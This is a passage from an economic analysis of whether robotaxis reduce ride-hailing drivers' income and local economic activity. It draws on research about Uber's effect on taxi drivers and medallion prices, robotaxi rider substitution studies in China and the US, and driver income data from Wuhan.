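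Repairs are the main exception, because the mechanic's wages and the garage's rent are likely to stay nearby, although much of the money for parts does not. If half of the maintenance bill became local income, it would equal about an eighth of the car's total cost. An even larger share of car wash spending stays local, but HR&A didn't include car washes, and most drivers spend far more on gas.

This weakens one part of Quartz's argument about Phoenix. Servicing a car locally supports local jobs, but at 8 cents a mile it supports far fewer than the driver's spending on rent and food does.

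### Who drives, and where they live

Most drivers are part-time, but full-time drivers earn more than half the money. In HR&A's Chicago sample, drivers worked at least 30 hours in about 30% of the weekly records. Those records accounted for 55% of the miles and, estimated from the averages, about 58% of gross pay. Slee used a stricter definition, at least 275 trips in a month, and found that one in eight drivers was full-time in December 2022 and that these drivers provided about 40% of trips.

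Driver turnover is also high. About 55,000 people drove for Uber in the Chicago region in an average month of 2024, but nearly 121,000 drove at some point in the year. Slee found that only about one in six new drivers was still active a year later. Similarly, in a 2018 JPMorgan Chase Institute study reported by Reisinger (2018), 58.3% of drivers had earnings in only one to three months of the year.

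So the typical driver doesn't represent the driver who earns the typical fare. Someone who drives for two months and quits has low costs and other income, but a rider is more likely to get a driver who works long hours and may have bought or rented the car to do it.

There is much less evidence on where drivers live. Pay studies usually group earnings by where people drive. HR&A, for example, uses Uber's definition of the Chicago region, which roughly matches the metropolitan area, so drivers from the suburbs count as local. That is reasonable for Chicago, but some San Francisco drivers commute long distances, and a few may live outside the Bay Area. Without a count of these long-distance commuters, any figure for the share of earnings that goes to residents is a guess.

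### A range for the local share

The estimates below apply to a metropolitan area. The driver's share and the car costs come from the evidence above. The low case allows for loan payments and unpaid miles that HR&A left out. The last two inputs are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's gross share of the fare | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Car costs as a share of gross pay | 40% | 30% | 22% |
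| Share of car costs that becomes local income | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Share of net earnings that goes to residents | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| **Local income as a share of the fare** | **29%** | **44%** | **59%** |

In the middle case, the driver receives $12 of a $20 fare and spends $3.60 on the car, of which 72 cents becomes local income. Residents get $7.98 of the remaining $8.40, so a total of $8.70 stays in the city. The calculation leaves out city fees, local insurance claims and the platforms' few local employees, all of which would raise the total slightly.

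The driver's share of the fare affects the estimate most, and it is also the number that Uber and Lyft could most easily settle by publishing their data. Where drivers live matters more if "local" means the city proper. If 40% of net earnings went to drivers who live outside San Francisco, the middle estimate for the city would fall from 44% to 29%.

A large part of an Uber or Lyft fare becomes local income, but probably less than half, so the first premise is true in a weaker form than critics often suggest. Even if every cent of a robotaxi fare left the area, replacing a $20 human-driven ride with a robotaxi ride would cost the local economy about $9 in income, before counting any re-spending.

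## What Uber and Lyft did to taxi drivers and city economies

Ride-hailing drivers today are in roughly the same position as taxi drivers around 2012, when Uber was starting to spread across the US. Waymo's critics can point to the taxi owners who went bankrupt in the years that followed, and its supporters can point to a different group, the hundreds of thousands of people who began driving for pay.

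The best evidence on drivers comes from tax records. *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) linked Census Bureau files based on self-employed people's tax returns to records of wages paid by employers. The linked records track the same drivers from year to year and show whether those who quit had other work. The detailed data run from 2010 to 2016 and cover nearly everyone who reported at least $1,000 in receipts from taxi, limousine or ride-hailing work.

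Uber spread gradually, from two metropolitan areas in 2011 to 70 by 2014 and 330 by 2019, by the study's count. This let the researchers compare changes in cities that had Uber with changes over the same period in cities that didn't, an approach economists call difference-in-differences. Because Uber went to the largest cities first, they also adjusted for lasting differences between cities and for recent job growth.

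### More drivers, mostly part-time

The number of self-employed drivers rose slowly for years, then jumped from about 209,000 in 2013 to 683,000 in 2016 and 1.3 million in 2019. Each additional year that Uber operated in a city raised the rate at which residents took up driving by an amount equal to about 65% of the average rate.

In 2016, 75% of new drivers also earned wages from an employer, up from 52% in 2013. New drivers' net earnings from driving averaged $2,110 that year, compared with $7,190 for people who had started in 2011 (both in 2015 dollars).

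Driving also became a more common fallback for people who lost their jobs in large layoffs. But even four years after Uber arrived, being laid off raised a person's chance of becoming a driver by only about five in 10,000.

### What happened to existing taxi drivers

Abraham and colleagues measured the effect on existing drivers by following people who drove in both 2009 and 2010. They split these drivers into two groups of about equal size, those with net earnings below $12,000 in 2010 and those with more. They also separated cities that limited the number of taxis from cities that didn't, and treated New York separately because it required Uber drivers to get a commercial license and take a training course.

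| Estimated effect four years after Uber's arrival | No limit on taxis | Limit on taxis, outside New York | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower earners' chance of quitting in a given year | +6.6 points | +4.4 points | +1.4 points |
| Lower earners' annual net earnings | −$636 | +$6 | +$915 |
| Higher earners' annual net earnings | −$1,195 | −$412 | +$919 |

Where the number of taxis was not limited, higher-earning drivers lost almost 7% of their 2010 earnings, but Uber had no clear effect on whether they quit. Lower-earning drivers were more likely to leave, and few of those who left took other jobs, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* (2024). The records don't give reasons for leaving, so some may have retired.

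Limits on taxis seem to have protected drivers' earnings, even though they didn't keep Uber drivers out. Apart from New York, newcomers were at least as common in cities with limits as in cities without them. Taxis had been scarce in cities with limits, so Uber may have attracted many riders whom taxis weren't serving. Many drivers there also rented their cabs, so if competition forced cab owners to lower the rent, the owners would have absorbed part of the loss. The study doesn't test either explanation.

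The New York results are less reliable than they appear in the table. They come from a single metropolitan area, where much else was changing, and their size depends heavily on the statistical model. For all existing New York drivers together, the estimated gain is $177 in one version of the model and $1,194 in another.

The earnings estimates also cover only people who kept driving. They stop in 2015, before the number of drivers nearly tripled again, so later losses could have been larger.

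### A second study finds a larger loss

Berger, Chen and Frey (2018), in *Drivers of disruption?*, estimated that existing taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10% after Uber arrived, relative to earnings in cities without it. They found no significant change in how much these drivers worked. Their data came from the American Community Survey, which samples about 1% of the population each year.

An earlier version by Berger, Chen and Frey (2017), also titled *Drivers of Disruption?*, covers the 50 largest metropolitan areas and separates employees from self-employed drivers. Employees' hourly earnings fell by up to 10%, while those of self-employed drivers rose by up to 10%. Only the fall was statistically significant, and it stopped being significant once the researchers allowed each city its own trend.

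The same version reports that self-employed drivers' total working time rose by almost 50%, but the estimate is so imprecise that the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a near tripling. *Drivers of Disruption?* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018), a summary from the researchers' institute, omits this uncertainty and describes the result as a rise in the number of drivers. The tax records are much better evidence of growth and show a far larger increase.

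The two studies differ on earnings partly because they measured different people. In 2010, the taxi and limousine industry had about 42,000 drivers who were employees and 163,000 who were self-employed. Berger and colleagues' clearest result is about employees, but Abraham and colleagues point out that more than half of the employed drivers in that occupation worked outside the taxi and limousine industry. The survey's self-employed group mixes longtime taxi drivers with people who had just joined Uber.

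The studies also differ in that one measured earnings per hour and the other earnings per year. Existing drivers seem to have driven more after Uber arrived, perhaps to limit their losses. In cities without taxi limits, higher earners' mileage rose by about 6%, according to a rough estimate that isn't statistically significant. If they drove 6% farther and earned 7% less, their earnings per mile fell by about 12%, close to the 10% drop in the other study.

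The tax study better shows what happened to the average taxi driver, because it followed the same people and most of them were self-employed. But both studies may share a weakness. Hall (2026) warns in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* that a common way of comparing cities can mislead when an innovation reaches them at different times and its effects change as it spreads.

Local outcomes can also be much worse than the average. In San Francisco, average rides per taxi fell by 65% between 2012 and 2014, according to city figures cited by Berger and colleagues. They note that nobody had directly linked the fall to Uber.

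### Why taxi medallions lost their value

Annual earnings don't include the largest loss, the drop in the value of taxi medallions. A medallion is a city permit, a metal plate on the hood, that lets a taxi pick up passengers who hail it on the street. New York created its medallions in 1937, when too many cabs were competing for passengers, and sold them for $10 each. The number stayed at 11,787 from the 1940s until the 1990s, while the city's economy grew. Owners could drive the cab themselves, rent it to other drivers or sell the medallion.

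Bagchi's *A Tale of Two Cities* treats a taxi medallion as a financial asset whose price should equal the present value of its future profits. If profits start at R dollars a year and grow at a rate g, and buyers want an annual return of r, the price is R/(r − g). If a medallion earns $50,000 a year, buyers want a 10% return, and they expect profits to grow by 5% a year, it is worth $50,000/0.05, or $1 million. If buyers stop expecting growth, its value falls to $500,000, even though it still earns $50,000 a year. If profits also fall by a third, it is worth about $333,000.

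New York taxi medallions sold for more than $1 million at their peak in 2013 and 2014. By the end of 2016, their price had fallen by about half, and the price of Chicago medallions had fallen by about 80%. New York medallions now sell for around $100,000, according to *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare* (Nessen and Khalifeh, 2026).

New York's medallion prices kept rising for about three years after Uber arrived in 2011, so Uber may not fully explain the damage. A 2019 New York Times investigation, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Brian M. Rosenthal of The New York Times*, attributed much of it to reckless lending. Medallion prices rose fivefold between 2002 and 2014, while drivers' incomes barely changed. Lenders stopped requiring down payments and issued interest-only loans. Near the peak, a typical buyer earned about $5,000 a month and paid about $4,500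 of it to lenders.

Nearly all of the industry veterans Rosenthal interviewed said the market would have collapsed even without ride-hailing. They were speaking in hindsight, but the figures support their view. Revenue per yellow cab had fallen by only about 10% since Uber's arrival, while medallion prices had fallen by 90%.

Still, New York's loans can't fully explain the collapse in prices there, because prices also collapsed elsewhere. In Toronto, the average price of a taxi license fell from about $250,000 to $80,000 between 2011 and 2017. In *Fighting for Fares*, Garnham and Stacey (2022) estimated that lost fares accounted for about 53% of that drop. They attributed the rest mainly to Uber's technology, which made licenses less attractive to own. Their model doesn't include a lending bubble, so it can't show how much one contributed.

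Most likely, lending pushed New York medallion prices far above what taxi income could support, and Uber then ended the belief that they would keep rising. Bagchi found that prices were lower when Google searches for Uber were higher, but couldn't separate Uber's effect from other changes at the time.

### Who bore the loss

Drivers who bought medallions late and borrowed heavily suffered most. About 4,000 drivers bought New York medallions between 2002 and 2014, and more than 950 medallion owners had filed for bankruptcy by 2019. Mohammed Hoque, an immigrant from Bangladesh, signed loans in 2014 that required him to repay $1.7 million. By the start of 2019 he had paid about $400,000 and still owed $915,000. Owners who sold near the peak in prices, or who had already taken out cash by refinancing, did much better.

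Many lenders also failed. Melrose Credit Union in Queens had held as much as $833 million in medallion loans (De La Hoz, 2018, *Credit Union Holding Taxi Medallion Loans Shutters, Leaving Drivers in Limbo*). The federal regulator of credit unions, the NCUA, reported that the failures of Melrose and five other credit unions cost its national insurance fund $744.9 million. The NCUA also says no credit union member has ever lost insured savings. The fund therefore spread part of New York's loss across the rest of the country.

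Investment funds bought many of the bankrupt owners' medallions, hoping prices would recover. One fund, MarbleGate, now owns more than 2,000. New York later arranged debt relief for drivers, but some lenders insisted on full repayment, so between 250 and 400 drivers were still left out in 2024, according to *'I Don't See No Future'* (Schisgall, 2024).

If all of New York's roughly 13,600 medallions had been worth $1 million at the peak, owners would have lost about $12 billion when the price fell to $100,000. Most of this was a loss on paper, since many owners had paid far less than $1 million. The loss was in the value of medallions, not in cars, drivers or rides. Medallions were valuable because they kept other taxis off the street, so part of what owners lost went to riders as lower fares and to new drivers as work.

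### What left the city and what stayed

Some taxi money had always left local economies. In New York, much of the profit probably stayed, because the fleets were mostly family businesses based in the city and several of the main lenders were local credit unions. But national banks such as Capital One also financed medallions. City studies found that fleet drivers typically worked 60 hours a week for less than the minimum wage. The city government collected more than $855 million from medallion sales and taxes under mayors Michael Bloomberg and Bill de Blasio.

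Uber and Lyft diverted part of this money to San Francisco. No source gives the total, but the tax records allow a rough estimate. The 368,000 people who began driving in 2016 took in about $3.8 billion that year, before expenses. Assuming the companies kept 25% in fees, they collected close to $1 billion from new drivers alone.

The new drivers kept about $780 million after expenses, more than double the roughly $360 million that new drivers earned in 2011. The true figure was probably higher, because tax rules let drivers deduct more than 50 cents a mile for their cars, and many cars cost less than that to run. These totals leave out people who started earlier and were still driving in 2016.

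Existing taxi drivers lost much less than the newcomers gained. About 119,000 people drove in both 2010 and 2011. If each had lost $1,200 a year, the total would have been about $140 million, a third of the increase in new drivers' earnings. This comparison leaves out the income of drivers who quit, the losses on medallions, and what the newcomers could have earned elsewhere. Even so, total pay for driving almost certainly rose, while the profits of local taxi firms fell.

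Uber may have helped other local businesses too. Hall cites research showing that ride-hailing increased demand for restaurants and similar places, in addition to benefiting riders directly. Robotaxis could have the same effect, because a restaurant gains a customer whether or not the car has a driver.

The available data don't show whether cities' total income rose. A city with few taxi medallions and many underemployed residents had a good chance of gaining. New York had more to lose because so many of its residents had borrowed against medallions.

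### How far the comparison applies to robotaxis

The main reason not to treat Uber's history as reassurance about jobs is that Uber made it much easier to become a paid driver, while Waymo removes the driver. Uber took a fee from each fare, but every additional ride also paid a driver who usually lived nearby. If robotaxis caused the same growth in rides, the extra trips would pay technicians and cleaners but no drivers.

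Berger and colleagues mention bank tellers, whose numbers in the US grew even as cash machines spread. That example is more encouraging for Uber drivers than for drivers competing with robotaxis. Cash machines took over one part of a teller's job, and Uber's app took over finding passengers, but a robotaxi does nearly all of a driver's job.

The experience of existing taxi drivers is more relevant, because they too faced a new competitor for the same passengers. But they could join Uber themselves. Abraham and colleagues count people who switched as still working in the industry, so the losses they measured are those that remained after some drivers had moved to the new service. Uber drivers can't become Waymo drivers, so losing the same number of rides could hurt them more than it hurt taxi drivers.

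Ride-hailing drivers, however, may depend less on driving than taxi drivers did. Of the established taxi drivers in 2011, 16% also earned wages from an employer, compared with 75% of the people who began driving in 2016. Many of today's drivers would therefore lose a second income, though full-time drivers would lose their main one.

Ride-hailing drivers also have no medallions to lose, though some may still owe money on cars they bought for the work. A car loan is a much smaller risk than a medallion loan, because the car is still useful if the fares disappear. Its owner can use it for deliveries or sell it in another city, and a driver who rents can usually return the car.

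Car payments can still be a heavy burden. *Driving to death* (Khalifeh, 2026) describes a New York yellow-cab driver who had agreed to pay at least $800 a week for three years to own his taxi and had fallen about $3,800 behind. Those payments would have totaled at least about $125,000, so they probably also covered the use of a medallion. A ride-hailing driver would normally owe much less, but would still have to make the payments in weeks when robotaxis took some of the fares.

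The losses from robotaxis may also take years to appear. Taxi drivers' losses grew each year Uber operated in their city, and New York medallions were still selling for record prices three years after Uber arrived. Waymo has carried passengers in Austin and Atlanta only since 2025, so steady earnings there to date would be weak evidence of what drivers will earn in 2030.

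## Whether robotaxis replace human-driven rides or add new ones

The second premise is that robotaxis replace human-driven rides and so reduce drivers' income. Counting robotaxi rides doesn't test this, because some passengers wouldn't otherwise have hired a driver. Someone who takes a Waymo to dinner might otherwise have called an Uber, but might also have taken the bus, driven or stayed home.

Suppose robotaxis provide 100 rides in a city where a human-driven ride costs $20. Under the middle estimates for an Uber or Lyft fare, the driver gets $12 and keeps $8.40 after car costs, and $8.70 of the fare becomes local income.

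| Human-driven rides replaced | Drivers' gross pay lost | Drivers' net earnings lost | Local income lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $360 | $252 | $261 |
| 60 | $720 | $504 | $522 |
| 90 | $1,080 | $756 | $783 |

The last column leaves out re-spending and any local income from the robotaxis. Robotaxis can also create work for drivers. Someone might take a Waymo to a concert, find none available afterward and call a Lyft home. If 100 robotaxi rides replaced 30 human-driven ones but led to 20 others, drivers would lose only 10 rides overall.

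Ordinary ride-hailing gives some idea of where robotaxi rides will come from. 48 Hills, a San Francisco news site, describes a study that tracked the trips of 9,600 people in three California regions. More than half of their ride-hailing trips replaced transit, walking, cycling or carpooling, or created new vehicle miles, but the rate of "induced travel" (trips people would not otherwise have made) was only 5.8%. If robotaxis follow the same pattern, most of their rides will be trips people would have made anyway, and transit agencies will lose some fares.

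Surveys of this kind can mislead, however. Hall gives the example of a traveler who sells her car because she can now call a ride when she needs one. When she calls one, it seems to replace a bus trip, but without ride-hailing she would have kept the car and driven.

### A near-random test in China

The most detailed evidence on riders comes from China. *Beyond Automation*, by Shen, Liang and colleagues, uses records from a large ride-hailing platform that introduced robotaxis in one district of a major city in May 2022. Riders there could request a human-driven car, a robotaxi, or both at once. When someone requested both, the platform's matching system chose between them without considering the rider's history or preferences, so who got a robotaxi among these riders was close to random.

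The study compares 5,813 riders who got at least one robotaxi with 9,407 who requested one but never got it, over the four months before and after the launch. Robotaxis cost about the same as standard rides. The two groups' ride counts had moved in parallel before the launch. Afterward, robotaxi riders took 23.2% more rides a week on the platform than expected from the comparison group's average. The rides they ordered without selecting the robotaxi option rose by 10.2%.

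Shen and colleagues conclude that robotaxis don't take business away from ordinary rides. Their numbers don't quite establish this, because their count of ordinary rides excludes trips on which a rider requested both kinds of car and got a driver, and those trips matter to drivers too. Total rides rose by 0.175 per rider per week, so if these riders took more than 0.175 robotaxi rides a week, their human-driven rides fell.

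The study's averages imply that riders took at most about 0.215 robotaxi rides a week. Drivers on the platform therefore lost at most about one ride for every five robotaxi trips, far below one-for-one replacement, and may have gained some.

The increase in ordinary rides is less certain than the increase in total rides. When Shen and colleagues instead used similar riders who had never requested a robotaxi as the comparison group, the effect on ordinary rides shrank to 0.017 a week and was no longer statistically significant. The effect on total rides grew slightly.

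The assignment may also be less random than it sounds. Someone who requests ten rides is more likely to get a robotaxi than someone who requests two, so people who began traveling more after the launch were more likely to be in the robotaxi group. The researchers found no rise in that group's ordinary rides before each person's first robotaxi trip. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that some people's travel increased later.

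Some of the extra rides probably came from rival companies. Many riders in China use Gaode, a map app that sends a request to several platforms at once. Among people who used both Gaode and the platform's own app, the share of ordinary requests made through the platform's app rose by about 6 percentage points in the robotaxi district and fell by 4.5 points elsewhere. This switching shifts income from one company's drivers to another's without raising the total earned by the city's drivers.

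Switching doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. Riders with no record of using Gaode also took more ordinary rides in the district, on more days and from more places. Some of them may have used other apps that the data didn't cover, though.

The closest American equivalents are Austin and Atlanta, where riders book Waymos through Uber. In San Francisco or Phoenix, a person who opens Waymo's app doesn't see Uber's drivers, so a good robotaxi ride is less likely to bring those drivers more business. Robotaxis were also scarce in the Chinese district, so people who liked them often had to take a human-driven ride instead. That would happen less often in a city with a thousand Waymos.

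### What Waymo's early users did

American data also suggest that many robotaxi rides are new. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) uses emailed receipts from established Uber riders in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix. It compares 268 people who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never used Waymo.

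| Average per rider | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rides, Waymo adopters | 22.8 | 25.3 | +11.0% |
| All rides, non-adopters | 12.9 | 11.4 | about −12% |
| Uber rides, Waymo adopters | 18.6 | about 16.0 | −13.8% |
| Uber rides, non-adopters | about 10.8 | about 9.4 | −13.2% |

Uber trips fell at almost the same rate among Waymo adopters as among other riders. If Waymo had simply replaced Uber, adopters' Uber trips should have fallen much more.

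The replacement rate is uncertain because YipitData doesn't report Lyft rides separately. Adopters took about four Lyft rides each in the first half of 2025, and about nine Lyft and Waymo rides combined a year later. If their Lyft use held steady, they took about five Waymo rides each, nearly all additional. If they gave up Lyft entirely, they took about nine Waymo rides each, and roughly four of those replaced human-driven rides. The replacement rate was therefore between zero and 45%, assuming that adopters' total rides would otherwise have fallen as fast as everyone else's.

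That assumption is doubtful. The adopters chose to try Waymo, and they already took 72% more Uber trips than the others. Someone who moves downtown and sells a car will probably take more rides of every kind, and may try Waymo for the same reason. Without Waymo, that person might have taken many more Uber trips. YipitData describes its results as associations, not causal estimates, and 268 people is a small group.

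Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* uses card-spending data to report that Uber users spent 7.5% less on Uber four quarters after their first Waymo ride. That decline alone is weak evidence that Waymo reduced their Uber spending, because YipitData's non-adopters cut their Uber trips by 13% in a year without using Waymo. The comparison is imperfect, since trips and spending aren't the same and the periods differ.

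Early users also differ from the people who will start using robotaxis later. In a USC Schaeffer Center survey of Los Angeles residents, only 5% had used a service like Waymo in the past year, compared with about 28% who had used ride-hailing with a driver. Robotaxi users were younger and more educated.

As robotaxis get cheaper, they should draw more people away from buses and private cars, but they should also leave fewer riders willing to pay extra for a driver. It isn't clear which effect will be larger. For the early users studied so far, an estimate of 90 human-driven rides replaced out of 100 looks too high. An estimate of 30 fits the data better, and 60 is possible if the comparison groups were poor.

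### Waymo's share of the market

Market share is the most commonly cited evidence that Waymo is taking drivers' work. YipitData estimated that in the area of San Francisco where Waymo operated, its share of gross bookings, the total amount that riders pay, went from nothing in August 2023 to 27% by April 2025. The estimate, which the investment firm BOND reproduces, comes from a panel of more than a million email accounts and counts dollars, not rides. The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) shortened it to 27% of the city's market, leaving out that it covers only Waymo's operating area.

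Truslow and Higgins of the Eno Center for Transportation, a policy research group, report that in June 2025 Waymo had about 20.5% of rides within its service area in San Francisco, 6% in Phoenix, 4% in Austin and 2.4% in Los Angeles. Lyft funded their work, though the center kept editorial control.

Waymo's higher prices would roughly account for the gap between its 27% share of spending and its 20.5% share of rides in San Francisco. Hall cites a finding that Waymo rides cost 31% to 41% more than comparable Uber or Lyft rides in 2025. At those prices, 20.5% of rides would have brought Waymo 25% to 27% of spending. The number of rides is the better measure of drivers' losses, because a passenger who pays $28 for a Waymo might have paid only $20 for an Uber.

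Even an accurate measure of Waymo's share of rides can't show how many human-driven rides it replaced. Suppose drivers in an area provide 100 rides an hour. Waymo could reach a 20% share by taking 20 of those rides, or by adding 25 new ones while drivers keep all 100. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how many human-driven rides there were before and after Waymo arrived, and how many there would have been without it.

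Waymo's share of rides varies too much between cities for one city's experience to represent another's. If every Waymo ride in June 2025 had replaced a human-driven one, drivers would have lost about 2% of rides in the Los Angeles service area and about a fifth in San Francisco's.

### How lost rides reach drivers

When drivers lose rides, their hourly pay may fall less than one would expect. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, studied what happened when Uber changed its base fares in 36 US cities between 2014 and 2017. (Jonathan V. Hall, who worked at Uber, is not the Jonathan D. Hall who reviewed the research on ride-hailing.)

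After a fare increase, drivers at first earned more per hour. The higher pay attracted more drivers and led existing ones to work longer, while the higher prices discouraged some riders, so utilization fell. After about eight weeks, hourly earnings were close to their original level. A 10% higher base fare reduced utilization by about 7% and raised hourly earnings by only 0.7%, too little to distinguish from zero. The process ran in reverse when Uber cut fares.

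The same reasoning applies when robotaxis take passengers. A driver's average gross pay per hour online is

w = p × D/H,

where p is pay per hour with a passenger, D is the total hours that drivers spend with passengers, and H is the total hours they spend online. D/H is utilization. If robotaxis reduce D by 20% and nobody stops driving, hourly pay falls by 20%. If some drivers then quit or work less, H falls and those who remain become busier.

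How far hourly pay recovers depends on e, the elasticity of driver hours, which is the percentage by which hours change when hourly pay changes by 1%. If p stays the same and D falls by 20%, hourly pay settles at 0.8^(1/(1+e)) times its old level.

| Elasticity of driver hours | Change in hourly pay | Change in hours online | Change in total driver pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | −16% | −5% | −20% |
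| 1.92 | −7% | −14% | −20% |
| 10 | −2% | −18% | −20% |

Jonathan D. Hall's review gives 0.31 as a typical labor supply elasticity for workers in general and cites an estimate of 1.92 for the median Uber driver. The elasticity for a whole city should be larger than for one driver, because people can also quit or never sign up. The third row uses an invented value that is closer to what happened after Uber's fare changes.

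In all three rows, drivers as a group lose 20% of their gross pay. A city could therefore lose a fifth of the income from driving while average hourly pay barely changed. Trips per hour can be misleading for the same reason. Quartz reported that drivers in five robotaxi areas completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour in late 2025, but that figure doesn't measure the total loss. The number of active drivers and their total hours are at least as important.

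The adjustment may be slower this time. Hall and colleagues studied changes in fares rather than a loss of passengers to a competitor, and Uber was growing quickly at the time. A driver who has bought a car for the work may keep driving for months at lower pay. Waymo also keeps adding cars, so drivers may still be adjusting to one expansion when the next arrives. But driver turnover is so high that much of the adjustment could happen through fewer people signing up. Two of the study's three authors were Uber employees and shareholders, though their contract gave the company no right to review the paper.

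Drivers who leave can also reduce demand for the ones who stay. Li and colleagues found that when Lyft's pay guarantee brought more driving, riders opened the app more often and completed more of the rides they requested. If this works in reverse, a city with fewer drivers will have longer waits, and some passengers will stop checking the app. Drivers as a group would then lose more rides than robotaxis took directly.

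### When one app controls both drivers and robotaxis

On a network with both robotaxis and human drivers, the platform decides which rides go to drivers. UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum* summarizes a model of this choice by the economists Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin. In their model, a platform that already owns or leases robotaxis has paid for them whether or not they carry anyone, so it earns more by using them before it pays a driver. It also tends to put them where demand is highest. Drivers get fewer and worse rides, and some quit.

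The share of drivers who quit can exceed the share of rides that robotaxis take. Suppose 40 drivers will work only if they average $20 an hour. Each hour they share 20 rides that pay $20 each and 40 that pay $10 each, for a total of $800. If robotaxis take the 20 higher-paying rides, the remaining $400 can support only 20 drivers at $20 an hour. Half the drivers then leave, although robotaxis took only a third of the rides.

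Each driver who stays must now complete two rides an hour, up from one and a half. They have less idle time, so a passenger is less likely to find a free car nearby. Some passengers give up, which lowers drivers' pay again.

Castro, Gao and Martin tested the idea in a simulation based on 1.1 million trips in New York, taken around midday on workdays in January 2020. With 13,000 human-driven cars and no robotaxis, 93% of people who requested a ride got one. With 9,000 robotaxis and no drivers, 84% did. Service fell by about 5% in Times Square and by 13% in Stapleton, a neighborhood on Staten Island. Average waits rose by about one minute in Times Square and by 20 minutes in some suburbs. Riders in the simulation cancel after 20 minutes, so those suburbs had almost no usable service.

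The all-robotaxi fleet was also much smaller, so the simulation shows that the most profitable fleet may not be large enough to serve everyone, not that a robotaxi serves passengers worse than a driver does. When service becomes too poor in the model, the platform sends better rides to drivers again, but only until it has enough robotaxis to do without them.

Drivers do better under other assumptions. *Ride-Sharing Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2019) models a platform that sends a robotaxi only when no driver is available at a location. Drivers lose less under this rule because robotaxis mainly take rides that no driver is available for. Under some conditions, the platform makes the most profit by keeping both drivers and robotaxis. But a platform with expensive cars sitting idle would have little reason to adopt the rule unless it needed to keep its drivers.

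Truslow and Higgins expect robotaxis to handle steady demand and human drivers to cover the peaks. Idle robotaxis still cost money, so a company won't buy enough of them to cover Friday night if many would sit parked on Tuesday morning. Early prices in San Francisco fit this pattern, since Waymo was cheaper than human-driven rides in the early morning and more expensive at rush hour. Working only the peaks would suit someone who drives a few evenings a week, but a full-time driver also needs the hours in between.

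These models best fit Austin and Atlanta, and only until Waymo leaves Uber's app there in January 2028. With separate apps, Uber can't give Waymo the best rides or reserve any for its own drivers. Truslow and Higgins cite modeling from Yale in which a separate robotaxi app draws passengers away from the human-driven platform, drivers leave, and prices rise. That result supports the case for the hybrid networks that Lyft, their funder, wants to run.

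University of Maryland researchers Tunay Tunca, Yi Xu and Daehoon Noh are more optimistic about platforms that rely on drivers. According to Maryland Smith Research (2026), they find that Uber and Lyft are still attractive to passengers and investors, at least for now. Shen and colleagues report that, in a 2023 paper by the same researchers, the platform with drivers often wins more of the market when customers are willing to wait, even if its costs are higher.

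## Whether drivers' earnings have fallen where robotaxis operate

Even if robotaxis replace some human-driven rides, the remaining drivers may not earn less, because others quit and leave them more passengers. Testing the rest of the second premise, that robotaxis reduce drivers' income, therefore requires evidence on drivers' pay.

The closest thing to a controlled test comes from Wuhan, China, where Baidu runs its Apollo Go robotaxis. Yu et al. collected more than 200,000 daily records of taxi drivers' income and, using difference-in-differences, estimated that the robotaxis reduced drivers' average daily income by 10.9% in the short run, probably because fewer people wanted taxis.

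### Taxi drivers in Wuhan

Yu et al. also surveyed the taxi drivers and found that robotaxis had increased their working hours and stress, made them less satisfied with the job, and encouraged them to look for other work. If drivers earned 10.9% less a day while working longer, their hourly income fell even more. With 5% more hours, for example, it would have fallen by about 15%.

The survey is weaker evidence than the income records, because drivers may blame robotaxis for changes that have other causes. China had 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers in 2024, up from 4.4 million two years earlier, according to a Reuters story in Khaleej Times. Many had turned to the work during an economic slowdown. That influx would have hurt taxi drivers even without robotaxis.

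Apollo Go rides were also much cheaper than regular taxis. The company's large-scale commercial service in Wuhan began in May 2024, according to Sun, Jing and colleagues in *技术革新对出租车司机职业的冲击*. Two months later, Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Baidu's Robotaxi Service Gathers Steam in Wuhan With Low Prices Amid Challenges*, reported paying 5.1 yuan (about 70 US cents) for a 12-kilometer ride that would have cost 29 yuan in a regular taxi. One rider interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) gave a similar comparison, and another mentioned coupons for 30% or 40% off.

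Almost any car service, with or without a driver, would take passengers from taxis if it offered a discount of more than 80%. Waymo charged more than Uber and Lyft in 2025, so its effect on drivers could be much smaller.

The estimated 10.9% loss of income is surprisingly large for the number of robotaxis. In July 2024, Wuhan had 18,000 licensed taxis and tens of thousands of ride-hailing cars, and the South China Morning Post's *In Wuhan, driverless taxis offer a peek into the future* called the robotaxi fleet tiny by comparison. If every licensed taxi lost 10.9% of its income, the total would equal the income of about 1,960 taxis. Apollo Go expanded after July 2024, and the drivers in the study may have worked mostly where its cars were common.

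Alternatively, the study may have measured income after fixed costs. If a driver takes in 500 yuan a day and spends 250 on renting and fueling the cab, losing 27 yuan in fares would reduce the driver's takings by about 5% but their income by almost 11%.

The abstract doesn't identify the comparison group, which makes the result harder to judge. If the comparison drivers worked in other cities, anything else that hurt Wuhan's taxis at the same time, such as a new subway line, could look like an effect of robotaxis. Having 200,000 records wouldn't solve this, because the subway line would affect all the Wuhan drivers at once. If the comparison drivers worked elsewhere in Wuhan, the estimate could be too small, because drivers who lost passengers to robotaxis might have moved into those areas and reduced earnings there too.

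American cities may also differ from Wuhan in how quickly robotaxis spread. *A Comparative Study of Robotaxi Implementation in San Francisco and Wuhan* (Lin, Dong and Tang, 2025) found that Apollo Go had expanded faster in Wuhan than Waymo had in San Francisco and covered a larger area. It attributes the difference more to government policy than to technology. The Wuhan study is good evidence that robotaxis can reduce drivers' income, but its 10.9% figure isn't a forecast for Phoenix or Atlanta.

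### Hourly pay in American cities

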